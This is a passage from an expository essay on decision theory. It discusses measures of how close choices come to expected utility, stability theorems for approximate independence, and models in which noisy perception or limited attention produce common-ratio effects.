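This version can disagree sharply with e\*. Suppose the person with 100 tokens had bought 33 points in account 1 and 33.5 in account 2. They would still have bought more points in the account where points cost twice as much, so e\* would still be 1. But swapping the two amounts would have saved only half a token, rather than the 20 tokens it would have saved in the original choice. The expected-utility version of Afriat's index is therefore 0.995 for the nearly even split and 0.8 for the original. One participant in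 the 2016 survey who split the points almost evenly had a perfect score on Polisson and colleagues' measure but a large e\*. e\* is therefore a poor guide to how much a person loses by such mistakes.

### Testing choices between lotteries

Experiments on the axioms usually offer pairs of lotteries instead of budgets. *Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data* (Lim and Strzalecki, 2026) shows that checking each axiom against the answers can miss violations of expected utility. In Allais's example with a shared prize, both choices are between mixtures of the same two underlying lotteries, and independence connects each choice to a choice between those two lotteries. If the experimenter never offered that choice, the recorded answers break no axiom, even though no utility function fits them.

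Lim and Strzalecki's remedy is to compare differences between lotteries. In the common-ratio problem, moving from the safer option to the riskier one changes the chances of winning nothing, 3,000 and 4,000 by +20, −100 and +80 percentage points in the first choice. In the second choice, the changes are +5, −25 and +20, a quarter as large. An expected-utility maximiser must therefore choose the same way both times. Extended to cover sums of several differences, this condition detects every violation in a finite record of choices.

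Looking for the utilities directly is easier still. Each prize has an unknown utility, and each answer gives an inequality, since the chosen lottery must have the higher expected utility. A computer can check in polynomial time whether any utilities satisfy all the inequalities. The smallest number of answers that must be discarded for a solution to exist would be a Houtman-Maks count for expected utility.

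Comparing differences also helps separate real violations from noise. In the usual common-ratio problem, the gap in expected utility is four times larger in the first choice, so random errors affect the two choices differently. Lim and Strzalecki suggest making the gaps equal by replacing the 80% chance of 4,000 with a lottery that has a 20% chance of 4,000, a 75% chance of 3,000 and a 5% chance of nothing. If errors are equally likely to favour either option and do not depend on the lotteries, an expected-utility maximiser should then choose the riskier option equally often in both choices.

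### What would random choice score?

A good score means little if almost any choices would have produced it. The most extreme case is choices13k, the largest collection of choices between pairs of lotteries. Lim and Strzalecki took each participant's most frequent answer to each question and found no violations of expected utility among 4,741 people. But the experimenters had drawn the prizes at random, so new questions kept introducing new prizes, and the utilities of those prizes could be set to fit the answers. In theory, when prizes are drawn from a continuous range, such data fit expected utility with probability 1, whatever people choose.

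The data become informative if we also require that more money is better. In that case 2,035 people faced questions that could have exposed a violation, and 414 of them committed one.

In budget experiments, economists often compare real people with simulated ones who choose at random from each budget line, a benchmark Stephen Bronars proposed in 1987. De Clippel and Rozen simulated 23,640 such people using the Dutch budgets. The real people were clearly more consistent, on both Afriat's index and de Clippel and Rozen's own.

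Echenique and colleagues also found that real participants had lower e\* scores than simulated people who chose completely at random. But simulated people who chose at random while avoiding dominated options had substantially lower scores than the real participants. Scoring lower than completely random choice is therefore weak evidence that someone is close to expected utility.

The benchmark also depends on the index. De Clippel and Rozen describe a consumer with 15 units of money who buys 3 of one good and 6 of another at prices of 1 and 2, then 6 and 3 when the prices are reversed. Afriat's index for these choices is 0.8, and random choices on the same budgets sometimes score lower. On de Clippel and Rozen's index, the consumer's choices are as inconsistent as any on those budgets can be.

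Therefore, no index can set a threshold for "close enough" by itself. An Afriat index of 0.8 might be impressive if the budgets expose most inconsistencies but poor if they expose few. The possible values of e\* also depend on the prices. In the 2016 survey, 172 people had the same score, 3.5925, because each needed their largest correction on the same budget line, where one account cost about 4.6 times as much as the other.

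To set a threshold for e\*, Echenique and colleagues assume that people maximise expected utility but misread prices at random, by amounts small enough that a person might plausibly not notice. They reject expected utility only if e\* is too large for such misreadings to explain. In their 2021 draft, under the assumptions least favourable to expected utility, they reject it for 30% of people in the Dutch survey and 11% and 21% in the American ones. Under other assumptions about which errors people fail to notice, the Dutch figure falls to 5%. These low rates don't show that everyone else is nearly an expected-utility maximiser, because the test allows for large misreadings.

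## If the axioms almost hold, does some utility function almost fit?

Measures such as e\* apply to a finite list of choices. Suppose instead that we know someone's preferences over every lottery, and that these preferences violate Independence only slightly. No expected-utility function fits them exactly, but one might still come close. Mathematicians were asking this kind of question about equations long before economists applied it to preferences.

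### Hyers's theorem

In 1940 Stanisław Ulam asked when a function that almost satisfies an equation must be close to one that satisfies it exactly. Donald Hyers gave a partial answer a year later. His theorem concerns additive functions, which satisfy f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Hyers-Ulam-Rassias stability* states it for very general spaces. For ordinary numbers, it says that if

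|f(x + y) − f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ε for all x and y,

then exactly one additive function a satisfies |f(x) − a(x)| ≤ ε for every x.

The proof uses repeated doubling. Setting y = x gives |f(2x) − 2f(x)| ≤ ε, and dividing by 2 gives |f(2x)/2 − f(x)| ≤ ε/2. Replacing x with 2x and halving again gives |f(4x)/4 − f(2x)/2| ≤ ε/4. Successive terms of the sequence f(x), f(2x)/2, f(4x)/4, … therefore differ by at most ε/2, ε/4, ε/8 and so on. These bounds add up to ε, so the sequence converges to a limit a(x) within ε of f(x).

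The limit is additive because f misses additivity by at most ε at 2ⁿx and 2ⁿy, and dividing by 2ⁿ reduces that error to at most ε/2ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows. It is also the only additive function that stays within ε of f, because two additive functions that differ at x differ n times as much at nx, and for large n that difference exceeds 2ε.

Rounding to the nearest whole number is a simple example. It sends 0.4 to 0 but 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 to 1, so it is additive only up to an error of 1. Doubling 0.4 n times, rounding the result and dividing by 2ⁿ gives 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.375, 0.375, 0.406, … for n = 0, 1, 2, …, which converges to 0.4. The same procedure works for any x, so it recovers the exact additive function f(x) = x from its rounded version.

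Expected utility has a similar property, since the expected utility of a mixture is the weighted average of the expected utilities of its parts. But a probability can't be doubled indefinitely, because it can't exceed 1, so lotteries need a different argument.

### Approximate reduction

Chambers and Echenique measure utility by indifference, as in the holiday example. They define u(A) as the probability p at which the person is indifferent between lottery A and a lottery that gives the best prize with probability p and the worst prize otherwise. This requires a best and a worst prize, and preferences that are complete, transitive, continuous and monotonic, meaning that a higher chance of the best prize instead of the worst is always better.

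Their main axiom, approximate reduction, requires that for any lotteries A and B and any p,

|u(pA + (1 − p)B) − p·u(A) − (1 − p)·u(B)| < ε.

For example, if A is as good as a 60% chance of the best prize and B is as good as a 20% chance, an even mixture of them must be as good as a 40% chance, give or take ε. The axiom's name is slightly misleading, because the Reduction axiom described earlier concerns different descriptions of one lottery, and these are already identical in Chambers and Echenique's notation. When ε is zero, their axiom plays the role of Independence.

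An experimenter can test the axiom for a given A, B and p by finding three points of indifference. Each test can set a lower bound on ε, but no finite number of tests can show that a given ε is large enough, because the axiom covers every lottery.

Theorem 1 compares u(A) with EU(A), the average of u over the prizes in A, weighted by their probabilities. If A has n possible prizes, with n at least 2, then

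|u(A) − EU(A)| < (n − 1)ε.

For a certain prize, the two are equal by definition.

To prove this, we remove one prize at a time. Suppose A gives prize x with probability p, and let B be the lottery over the remaining prizes, given that x doesn't come up. Then A is the mixture px + (1 − p)B, so by the axiom, u(A) is within ε of p·u(x) + (1 − p)·u(B). We then split B in the same way. Each split adds an error of less than ε, and after n − 1 splits only single prizes remain.

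With three prizes and ε = 0.02, u and EU differ by less than 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who chooses by EU instead of u might overrate the lottery they take by almost 0.04 and underrate the one they reject by almost 0.04, so they lose less than 0.08, the equivalent of eight percentage points of their chance of the best prize. The theorem therefore connects two of the meanings of "approximately rational" given at the beginning. If someone's preferences almost satisfy the axioms, then choosing by a nearby expected-utility function is almost optimal by those preferences.

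It does not determine which of two lotteries with similar scores the person prefers. With ε = 0.02, someone with the same utilities for the three holidays as before could prefer lottery L to lottery M, even though M scores 0.03 higher.

Conversely, if some expected-utility function is within ε of a function that represents the person's preferences, and the two agree on certain prizes, then approximate reduction holds with 4ε. The person finds A as good as some chance α of the best prize, so the representing function gives both the same value. The expected-utility function is within ε of that value for both, so the expected utility of A is within 2ε of α. The same is true of B and of the mixture. The errors for A and B average to less than 2ε, and the mixture adds less than 2ε more.

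### A person who switches but nearly fits

A small violation of this kind can still produce the common-ratio pattern. Suppose Carol assigns the values 0, 0.75 and 1 to winning nothing, 3,000 and 4,000. She scores a lottery by averaging these values and adding a quarter of the square of her total chance of winning anything. A certain 3,000 scores 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. An 82.8% chance of 4,000 also scores about 1, so u(3,000) is about 0.828.

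| Lottery | Carol's score | u | EU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 for certain | 1.000 | 0.828 | 0.828 |
| 80% chance of 4,000 | 0.960 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 0.203 | 0.194 | 0.207 |
| 20% chance of 4,000 | 0.210 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

Carol prefers a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000 but prefers a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000, as most people did in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment. Yet her preferences satisfy approximate reduction with ε = 0.02, and u and EU never differ by more than about 0.016. If she followed EU, she would choose the 25% chance of 3,000 and lose about 0.006 in utility, equivalent to lowering her chance of winning 4,000 by just over half a percentage point.

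The theorem's bound of 0.04 is larger than necessary here. When the only prizes are the best, the worst and one in between, removing the middle prize leaves a lottery over the best and worst, for which u and EU agree exactly. This takes one split instead of two, so the gap is less than ε.

### Splitting the prizes in half

Theorem 1 becomes useless for lotteries with many prizes. With 1,000 prizes and ε = 0.02, it allows a gap of almost 20 on a scale that only goes from 0 to 1.

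Splitting the prizes more evenly gives a much better bound, which we derive here and which is not in Chambers and Echenique's paper. Divide the prizes into two groups of equal size, or as near as possible. The lottery is a mixture of a lottery over one group and a lottery over the other, so the axiom adds an error of less than ε. Then divide each group in half again. The errors from the two halves don't add up, because they enter as a weighted average, which is no larger than the bigger of them. Each round of halving therefore costs at most ε, however many groups there are. The number of rounds needed to reach single prizes is log₂ n, rounded up, so

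|u(A) − EU(A)| < ε × log₂ n, with log₂ n rounded up.

For 1,000 prizes, this is 10ε, or 0.2 when ε is 0.02.

The logarithm also appears in a related problem. *A General Theory of Almost Convex Functions* (Dilworth, Howard and Roberts, 2018) studies functions whose value at a mixture exceeds the average of their values at the two ends by at most ε. It gives the best possible bounds for such functions, which apply here because both u and −u meet the condition. The bound is 2ε for four prizes and 5ε/3 for three, whereas halving gives 2ε for both. With three equally likely prizes, splitting off one adds an error of up to ε, and separating the other two adds up to another ε, weighted by their combined probability of two-thirds.

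### Approximate independence

Theorem 2 starts from an axiom closer to Independence, called approximate independence. If a person is indifferent between A and B, the axiom requires that, for any C and any p, there is some p′ less than ε away from p for which they are indifferent between pA + (1 − p)C and p′B + (1 − p′)C. Exact Independence requires this indifference to hold with p′ = p.

Chambers and Echenique prove that u and EU then differ by less than n²ε, where n is the number of prizes. (Their theorem statement omits monotonicity, but the proof uses it.) They replace each prize with an equally good mixture of the best and worst prizes, and each replacement slightly shifts the proportions. The bound contains n² because up to n shifts can affect each of n proportions.

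This bound is weak even for short lists. With ten prizes and ε = 0.02, it allows a gap of 2, which is no restriction. We can improve it by using approximate reduction. Suppose we have a mixture of A and B, and we replace first A and then B with an equally good mixture of the best and worst prizes. Each replacement changes the mixing proportion by less than ε, so the total change is less than 2ε. Because the utilities of A and B both lie between 0 and 1, their weighted average also changes by less than 2ε. Approximate independence with ε therefore implies approximate reduction with 2ε, and the earlier bounds still hold once we double them. The final column below uses this argument.

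| Number of prizes | Theorem 1, one prize at a time | Halving | Theorem 2 | Halving, from approximate independence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2ε | 2ε | 9ε | 4ε |
| 4 | 3ε | 2ε | 16ε | 4ε |
| 10 | 9ε | 4ε | 100ε | 8ε |
| 1,000 | 999ε | 10ε | 1,000,000ε | 20ε |

Chambers and Echenique leave open whether Theorem 2 has a converse like Theorem 1's. A small example, also constructed here, shows that the obvious version is false. Suppose someone finds a film and a meal each exactly as good as gamble G, an even chance of the best or worst prize. They rank lotteries by expected utility plus a bonus for variety, equal to 4δ times the chance of the film times the chance of the meal. Expected utility is then never wrong by more than δ. A coin toss between the film and the meal has utility 0.5 + δ. If we replace the film with G, there is no bonus, and every mixture of G and the meal has utility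 exactly 0.5. However small δ is, no change in the proportions makes the person indifferent between the new mixture and the original coin toss, so proportions are a poor measure of error when the things being mixed are equally good.

### How small are real violations?

Chambers and Echenique illustrate a small violation with the common-ratio problem. They use a version of prospect theory with parameters that George Wu and Richard Gonzalez estimated in 1996. A person with these parameters switches in the usual way. If the 25% chance of 3,000 becomes 27%, the person prefers the 3,000 both times and the conflict disappears. By the same formula, raising the chance to about 25.3% would be enough.

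For lotteries that give either the best prize or the worst, the decision weights in this estimate differ from the probabilities by at most about 0.1.

These numbers understate the violation by the theorems' standard, because removing the conflict between four particular lotteries requires less than satisfying the axiom everywhere. Under the same parameters, 3,000 for certain is as good as a 94% chance of 4,000. Exact reduction would make a 25% chance of 3,000 as good as a 23.4% chance of 4,000, but the formula makes it only as good as a 19.8% chance. This mixture alone therefore requires an ε above 0.03. For a 70% chance of 3,000, the discrepancy is about 0.074. If ε is that large, Theorem 1 allows a gap of about 0.15 for three prizes and a loss of almost 0.3.

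Other parameter estimates depart further from expected utility. With the 1992 median parameters, the discrepancy for a 25% chance of 3,000 is about 0.085, more than twice as large. The theorems guarantee a close fit for someone like Carol, but their guarantee for a typical prospect-theory chooser is loose.

The bounds are tightest for lotteries with only two or three prizes, which most experiments use. u and EU are equal when a prize is certain, so by continuity they stay close when a prize is nearly certain, though continuity doesn't determine how close.

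### What has to hold exactly

These theorems allow only the independence axiom to hold approximately. Completeness, transitivity and continuity must hold exactly, because the proofs rely on each lottery having a single place on a scale made of mixtures of the best and worst prizes. Without completeness, a person might be unable to compare a lottery with many of these mixtures, and without continuity, there might be no mixture they find equally good. The theorems don't cover the program that treated holidays with similar scores as tied, because its ties break transitivity.

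The program that rounded each score to one decimal place violates monotonicity, because it treats a 30% and a 34% chance of the seaside as equally good. But its unrounded scores are an expected-utility function, and they never differ from the rounded scores by more than 0.05. So a preference can have a close expected-utility approximation without meeting the conditions of either theorem.

For almost-transitive preferences, any comparable result depends on how we measure "almost". Choices alone don't reveal how strong a preference is, so if someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, we can't tell whether the cycle comes from strong preferences or faint ones. If we can measure the strength of each preference, Hyers's kind of result is easy to prove. Let d(A, B) be the most that a person would pay to have A instead of B or, if they prefer B, minus the most they would pay to have B instead of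 A. Exact consistency requires d(A, B) + d(B, C) = d(A, C). If this holds to within ε for all options on a finite list, we can give each option A a utility u(A) equal to the average of d(A, C) over every C on the list. Then u(A) − u(B) is the average of d(A, C) − d(B, C), and each of these differences is within ε of d(A, B), so u(A) − u(B) is also within ε of d(A, B).

For example, someone might pay £3 to get A instead of B, £3 to get B instead of C, but only £5 to get A instead of C. The method gives A, B and C utilities of about 2.67, 0 and −2.67, and the differences between these match each payment to within 34p. If the person would instead pay a penny for each step around a cycle, the method gives all three options a utility of 0, and the person is within a penny of being indifferent between them.

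This argument covers only riskless options, and it needs more information than choices alone provide. Some theorists drop transitivity altogether. Ke and Zhao (2023), in *From Local Utility to Neural Networks*, describe a result by Hara, Ok and Riella that assumes Independence but not completeness, transitivity or continuity. It represents a person by several groups of expected-utility functions. The person prefers A to B exactly when every group contains a function that ranks A above B. This representation is exact, but it doesn't measure how far the person is from having a single utility function.

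### When violations grow with the stakes

Chambers and Echenique also consider ambiguity, where a person doesn't know the probabilities. The options are now bets that pay an amount of money that depends on which event occurs. The value of a bet is the certain payment that the person finds equally good. For simplicity, Chambers and Echenique assume that a person who knew the probabilities would be risk-neutral.

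Payments have no upper limit in this model, so Hyers's doubling argument works almost unchanged. If the value of a half-and-half mixture of two bets is always within ε of the average of their values, then some set of probabilities gives every bet an expected payment within 2ε of its value. For example, the person's probability for red is the limit of what a bet on red is worth to them per pound as the stake keeps doubling.

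Violations may grow with the stakes as long as they grow sufficiently more slowly than the stakes do. This condition rules out maxmin preferences, a standard model of ambiguity aversion in which people consider a range of probabilities and value each bet by the worst of them. Suppose an urn contains only red and black balls, and a person thinks that between 40% and 60% of them are red. They value a £100 bet on red at £40, and a £100 bet on black at £40. But holding half of each bet pays £50 whichever colour is drawn, so they value this mixture at £50, which is £10 above the average value of the two bets. The discrepancy grows in proportion to the stakes, so it is £100 if the bets are for £1,000.

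No single set of probabilities can match such a person's values to within a fixed amount at every stake. For example, treating red and black as equally likely overvalues a £100 bet on red by £10 and a £1 million bet by £100,000. If the stakes are limited, the error is limited too, and in this example it is never more than 10% of the largest possible payment.

Other models of ambiguity fit better. Chambers and Echenique give an example in which the person's aversion to ambiguity fades as the stakes rise, and expected payment is never wrong by more than one unit of money. So expected payment could closely approximate the preferences of someone who is strongly ambiguity-averse about small bets, if "closely" means within a fixed sum that is small compared with the largest bets.

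The same doubling method applies to delayed rewards. Suppose that delaying two rewards equally never changes the rate at which a person would trade one for the other by more than a factor of 1 + ε. Then exponential discounting fits the person's discount factors to within about the same factor. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves a similar result for groups. The Pareto principle requires a group to respect its members' unanimous preferences. If the group violates it only slightly, the group's utility is close to a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

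### Machina's local utility functions

In *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom*, Machina (1982) found another way to keep most of expected utility theory without Independence. He assumed instead that preferences are smooth, meaning that a person's valuation of a lottery changes without kinks or jumps as the probabilities change. Just as a smooth curve looks nearly straight up close, a smooth valuation is nearly linear in the probabilities around any given lottery, and linearity is what expected utility requires. Every lottery therefore has a "local utility function", which correctly ranks sufficiently small changes to that lottery unless it rates them as equal.

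Carol's preferences are smooth, so we can calculate her local utilities. Let q be her total chance of winning. A small increase in the chance of a prize raises her score by that increase times the sum of the prize's own value and q/2. Her local utilities are therefore 0 for winning nothing, 0.75 + q/2 for 3,000 and 1 + q/2 for 4,000.

Large changes need more than one local utility function. Machina (1985), in *Generalized Expected Utility Analysis and the Nature of Observed Violations*, moves from one lottery to the other in many tiny steps and adds up the local changes. For Carol, this is the same as using the local utilities at the midpoint. In both of her choices, expected utility favours the 3,000 if it is worth more than 0.8 times as much as 4,000, and the 4,000 if it is worth less. Between a certain 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000, the midpoint is q = 0.9, where the ratio is 0.83,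 so Carol chooses the 3,000. Between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, the midpoint is q = 0.225, where the ratio is 0.78, so she chooses the 4,000.

Many standard results still hold when every local utility function shares a property. For example, a person is risk-averse everywhere exactly when all of their local utility functions are concave, meaning that each extra pound adds no more utility than the one before. Machina still assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. He regards dropping either assumption as a fundamental break with the traditional theory of choice, whereas dropping Independence only changes the form of the function that a person maximises.

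Smoothness doesn't limit how much the local functions may differ from one another, so it gives no guarantee like Chambers and Echenique's. For example, someone with smooth preferences might value 3,000 for sure as much as a 99% chance of 4,000, but value a 50% chance of 3,000 only as much as a 25% chance of 4,000. Given the first preference, expected utility would make the 50% chance of 3,000 as good as a 49.5% chance of 4,000, which is 24.5 percentage points too high. This person has a good utility function for small changes to any one lottery, but the function that matches how they value guaranteed prizes is a poor guide to their other preferences.

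Machina's local functions are also only approximate, even for small changes. Ke and Zhao point out that if Independence held exactly among all the lotteries close to any given one, it would hold everywhere, because these neighbourhoods overlap and would have to share a utility function. They therefore require Independence around each lottery only for mixtures with that lottery itself. Together with completeness, transitivity and continuity, this weaker axiom divides the lotteries into regions within which Independence holds exactly. The person can then maximise expected utility exactly inside each region and still choose differently when the options lie in different regions.

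## How does a utility maximiser choose when its calculations are noisy?

The theorems about almost-rational preferences assume that a person has one fixed ranking of lotteries. But people often change their answer when they face the same question again, as most of Agranov and Ortoleva's students did. Economists call this stochastic choice, and a model of it gives the probability of each answer.

One possible explanation is that the person is an explicit maximiser whose calculations are noisy. Even if the errors favour each option equally often, they can produce something very much like the common-ratio effect instead of cancelling out over many choices.

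### The logit rule

Suppose someone adds a random error to the expected utility of each lottery and then picks the lottery with the higher score. With one convenient distribution of errors, this gives the logit rule:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(EU(A) − EU(B))/s)),

where s measures the amount of noise. If the two expected utilities are equal, the person picks each lottery half the time. If A is better by s, they pick A 73% of the time, and if A is better by 3s, they pick it 95% of the time. Larger differences in utility therefore make choices more reliable. In the holiday example, someone with s = 0.03 would choose lottery M, worth 0.65, over lottery L, worth 0.62, on about 73% of occasions.

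The rule is easier to work with using odds. The natural logarithm of the odds of choosing A is (EU(A) − EU(B))/s, so halving the difference in utility changes the odds to their square root.

### How noise imitates the common-ratio effect

The second choice in the common-ratio problem cuts the chance of winning 3,000 from 100% to 25% and the chance of winning 4,000 from 80% to 20%. Dividing both chances by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four.

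Suppose a person slightly prefers the safer option and chooses it 75% of the time in the first pair, which is odds of 3 to 1. In the second pair, the odds are the fourth root of 3, or about 1.32 to 1, so they choose the safer option only 57% of the time. If the errors in the two choices are independent, the four possible patterns have these probabilities:

| | Safer option second | Riskier option second |
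| --- | --- | --- |
| Safer option first | 43% | 32% |
| Riskier option first | 14% | 11% |

The usual common-ratio pattern occurs 32% of the time and its reverse 14%, although the person's utility function never changes. The errors in the scores are unbiased, but they affect the second choice more, moving its probabilities closer to 50%.

The direction of the effect depends on which option the person prefers. Someone who chose the *riskier* option 75% of the time in the first pair would show the reverse pattern more often. Experimenters have mostly asked questions where most people prefer the sure prize, so this kind of noise would tend to produce the usual pattern.

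However, logit noise can't reverse one person's majority choice. The difference in utility has the same sign in both pairs, whatever its size, so someone who picks the safer option more than half the time in the first pair will also do so in the second.

In a group, by contrast, the majority choice can switch between the two pairs even if no individual's preference does. Suppose 70% of people mildly prefer the safer option, choosing it 90% of the time in the first pair and 63% in the second, while everyone else strongly prefers the riskier option and always takes it. The group then chooses the safer option 63% of the time in the first pair and 44% in the second.

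McGranaghan and colleagues calculated how far noise alone can lower the share of people choosing the safer option, assuming people choose what they prefer at least half the time. When 80% of a group takes the safer option in the first pair, as in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment, the share in the second pair can be as low as 30% if noise may affect different people's choices differently. If everyone's choices are at least as noisy in the second pair, as under the logit rule, the minimum is 40%. The observed share was 35%, but chance could easily produce a five-point shortfall among 95 people.

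### Asking for valuations

To separate noise from preference, McGranaghan and colleagues asked people for points of indifference. They asked, for example, what sure payment is as good as an 80% chance of $30, and what prize makes a 20% chance of winning it as good as a 16% chance of $30. An expected-utility maximiser gives the same answer to both questions. A person with the common-ratio preference gives a higher answer to the second, because the smaller prize no longer has the advantage of being certain. Symmetric noise alone should put the second answer above the first as often as below it.

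The 900 participants answered questions of this kind for various probabilities. Some questions asked for the smaller prize and others for the larger, which made 30 comparisons. Five comparisons significantly favoured the common-ratio preference and eleven significantly favoured the opposite. McGranaghan and colleagues conclude that there is no systematic common-ratio preference.

The five exceptions include both comparisons closest to Kahneman and Tversky's problem, in which an 80% chance of winning is cut to a fifth. Even there, the average effect on the smaller prize was only $1.00. Prospect theory, fitted to the same people's valuations of the original lotteries, predicts that the second answer will be $7.84 higher than the first.

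The same participants also made ordinary choices. In one pair of questions, 74 people chose between $22 for certain and a 90% chance of $30, and then between the same prizes with the probabilities reduced to 40% and 36%. The usual common-ratio pattern appeared in 32% of them and its reverse in 14%, which happens to match the logit example. But when they gave valuations, their answers leaned slightly in the reverse direction.

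### Can valuations be trusted?

*Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) points out that noise can also make valuations misleading, by making their averages differ when the preference is the same. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of money and a gamble is worth 4 units of utility, or $16. If an error is equally likely to add or subtract 1 unit, they report $25 or $9, which averages $17. If the probabilities are halved, the same error is equivalent to 2 units on this scale, so they report $36 or $4, which averages $20.

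This bias would make a common-ratio preference appear where none exists, so it can't explain why McGranaghan and colleagues failed to find one. But Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that if the size of the noise can differ between tasks, expected-utility maximisers can produce any pair of average valuations. Counting how many people give a higher answer to the second question avoids the problem with averages, but it can also give almost any result if the errors in the two answers are correlated in certain ways.

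Echenique and Tserenjigmid prefer to check whether the majority choice changes between the pairs. By this test, 41% of the 143 designs that Blavatskyy and colleagues collected show the common-ratio effect and 7% show the reverse. In McGranaghan and colleagues' choice experiments, the effect and its reverse each occur 10% of the time.

They argue that the difference comes partly from which questions the experimenters asked. They simulated a prospect-theory chooser on 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities, and only 383 produced the effect, all with a sure prize within 20% of the gamble's average payoff. If one option is much better than the other, a person chooses it both times, whatever theory describes their choices.

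A change of majority is good evidence against expected utility when one person answers many times. Most of these data come from groups in which each person answered once, and a mixture of people can change the majority without anyone violating expected utility. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that allowing for every possible mixture makes the theory almost impossible to reject. In 10,000 simulated experiments with a prospect-theory chooser, a test that allowed for every mixture rejected expected utility three times, and the majority test rejected it 9,727 times. This result is a strong reason to collect better data, but it doesn't show what the individuals in those groups preferred.

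### Using response times

Asking a person the same question many times helps, but their majority choice may not reveal their preference if the errors are lopsided. Suppose A is better than B by 0.1. Three-quarters of the time, an error reduces A's apparent advantage by 0.2, and the rest of the time it increases it by 0.6. The errors average zero, but the person chooses B 75% of the time.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues avoid this problem in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences* by timing each choice. People usually decide faster when one option seems much better. In the example, A seems better by 0.7 whenever the person chooses A, and B seems better by only 0.1 whenever the person chooses B, so the person chooses A quickly and B slowly.

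For any time t, we can count how often the person chose A and how often they chose B within t seconds. If A is ahead at every t, then apparent advantages above any given size are more common for A than for B. The average apparent advantage must therefore favour A, and since the errors average zero, the true advantage must too. This holds for any utility function and any distribution of errors, as long as larger apparent differences lead to faster choices. In the lopsided example, A is ahead among the fast choices and B is ahead overall, so we correctly draw no conclusion.

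Alós-Ferrer and colleagues had 115 students in Zurich make each of 18 choices eleven times. Every student was inconsistent at least once, but their method identified a preference in 89% of cases. In the three common-ratio problems, between 9% and 14% of students preferred the riskier option when the alternative was certain, compared with 52% to 65% when the probabilities were scaled down. The preferences of at least a third of the students in each problem must therefore have reversed.

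These results are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. The Zurich experiment found the preference using traditional questions, with closely matched options and a sure prize. McGranaghan and colleagues searched much more widely and found that it isn't general. Their follow-up, *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026), reports patterns, across the range of probabilities, that the leading alternatives to expected utility don't explain either.

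### Noise from a few mental samples

The logit rule describes how noise affects choices but not where the noise comes from. It may arise because people estimate an option's value by imagining a few of the ways it could turn out.

Suppose someone who values money at face value imagines one outcome for each option and picks the option with the better outcome. They choose an 80% chance of 4,000 over a certain 3,000 whenever they imagine winning, which is 80% of the time. In the second common-ratio choice, they imagine winning the 4,000, with or without the 3,000, 20% of the time, and only the 3,000 another 20% of the time. The other 60% of the time, they imagine winning nothing from either option and have to guess. They therefore choose each option half the time, although the riskier one still has the higher average payoff.

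A person who imagines only a few possible outcomes will usually overlook rare events. Someone who imagines ten will miss a 1-in-100 disaster about 90% of the time. In 2018 Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and Ming Hsu argued that someone who can imagine only a few outcomes should imagine extreme ones more often than their probabilities warrant, then give each of them less weight to compensate. This makes the estimates less erratic, but with few samples the correction is incomplete, so extreme outcomes still count for too much. The result resembles the exaggeration of small probabilities in prospect theory.

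### Noise in the perception of numbers

A person's sense of the numbers themselves may be imprecise. In *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021) use this imprecision to explain why people are so cautious about small gambles and why their answers vary.

In one simple model, a person has a noisy impression of the logarithm of each amount of money. Since the impression may be wrong, the person does best to adjust it towards the amounts they usually encounter. This makes large amounts seem smaller and small amounts larger. If one prize is R times another, the person on average treats it as only R^β times as large, where β is less than 1 and falls as the noise increases.

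With β = 0.8, a person choosing between £10 for certain and a 50% chance of a prize is indifferent when the prize is about £23.80, rather than £20. The prize has to *seem* twice as large as £10, so the ratio R of the prize to £10 must satisfy R^0.8 = 2. The person looks risk-averse although they are trying to maximise their average payoff, and their rule is optimal given how imprecisely they perceive the numbers.

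More generally, they choose a chance p of X over a certain amount C more than half the time when

p·X^β > C^β.

This is exactly how someone maximising expected utility with the utility function u(x) = x^β would choose. A utility function fitted to the person's majority choices would fit well, but it would not show what the person was trying to maximise, because its curvature would come from errors in perception.

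If the person perceives probabilities exactly, noise in the prizes doesn't produce a common-ratio effect. Dividing both chances of winning by four doesn't change how the prizes compare, so the person chooses the safer option equally often in both pairs. Noise in the prizes therefore has different effects from noise in the final scores, even if both make the first choice equally unreliable.

### Noise from limited attention

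A person can often reduce noise by paying more attention, but attention is costly. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, derive the best way to choose when the cost of information is proportional to how much it reduces uncertainty, as measured by Shannon entropy. The probability of choosing option i is

P(i) = qᵢe^(vᵢ/λ) / (q₁e^(v₁/λ) + … + qₙe^(vₙ/λ)),

where vᵢ is the option's true value, λ is the price of information, and qᵢ is how often the person would choose option i on average across all the situations they thought possible. If the options look alike in advance, the q's are equal and cancel, which leaves the logit rule with s = λ.

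Otherwise, choices also depend on prior expectations. Suppose a shopper would buy their usual brand 80% of the time overall and a new brand 20%. On a day when the new brand is better by λ, the odds of buying it are e × 0.2/0.8, or about 0.68 to 1, so they buy it only about 40% of the time. Finding out that it was better would have taken more attention than the shopper thought worthwhile.

Matějka and McKay's model also handles duplicate options more sensibly than the ordinary logit rule. If a train and a bus are equally attractive, the logit rule gives each a probability of one-half. Adding a second, identical bus reduces the train's probability to one-third. In their model, the traveller treats the two buses as one option, and the train's probability stays at one-half.

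The exact formula depends on how one measures the cost of information. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for given prior beliefs, other cost functions can produce the choice probabilities of any model that adds random errors to utilities. Choices that fit the logit rule therefore don't prove that limited attention caused the noise.

If limited attention is the cause, some common-ratio switching is reasonable. A mistake in the second pair loses a quarter as much expected utility as a mistake in the first, so it is worth less effort to avoid.

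### Are the errors about risk at all?

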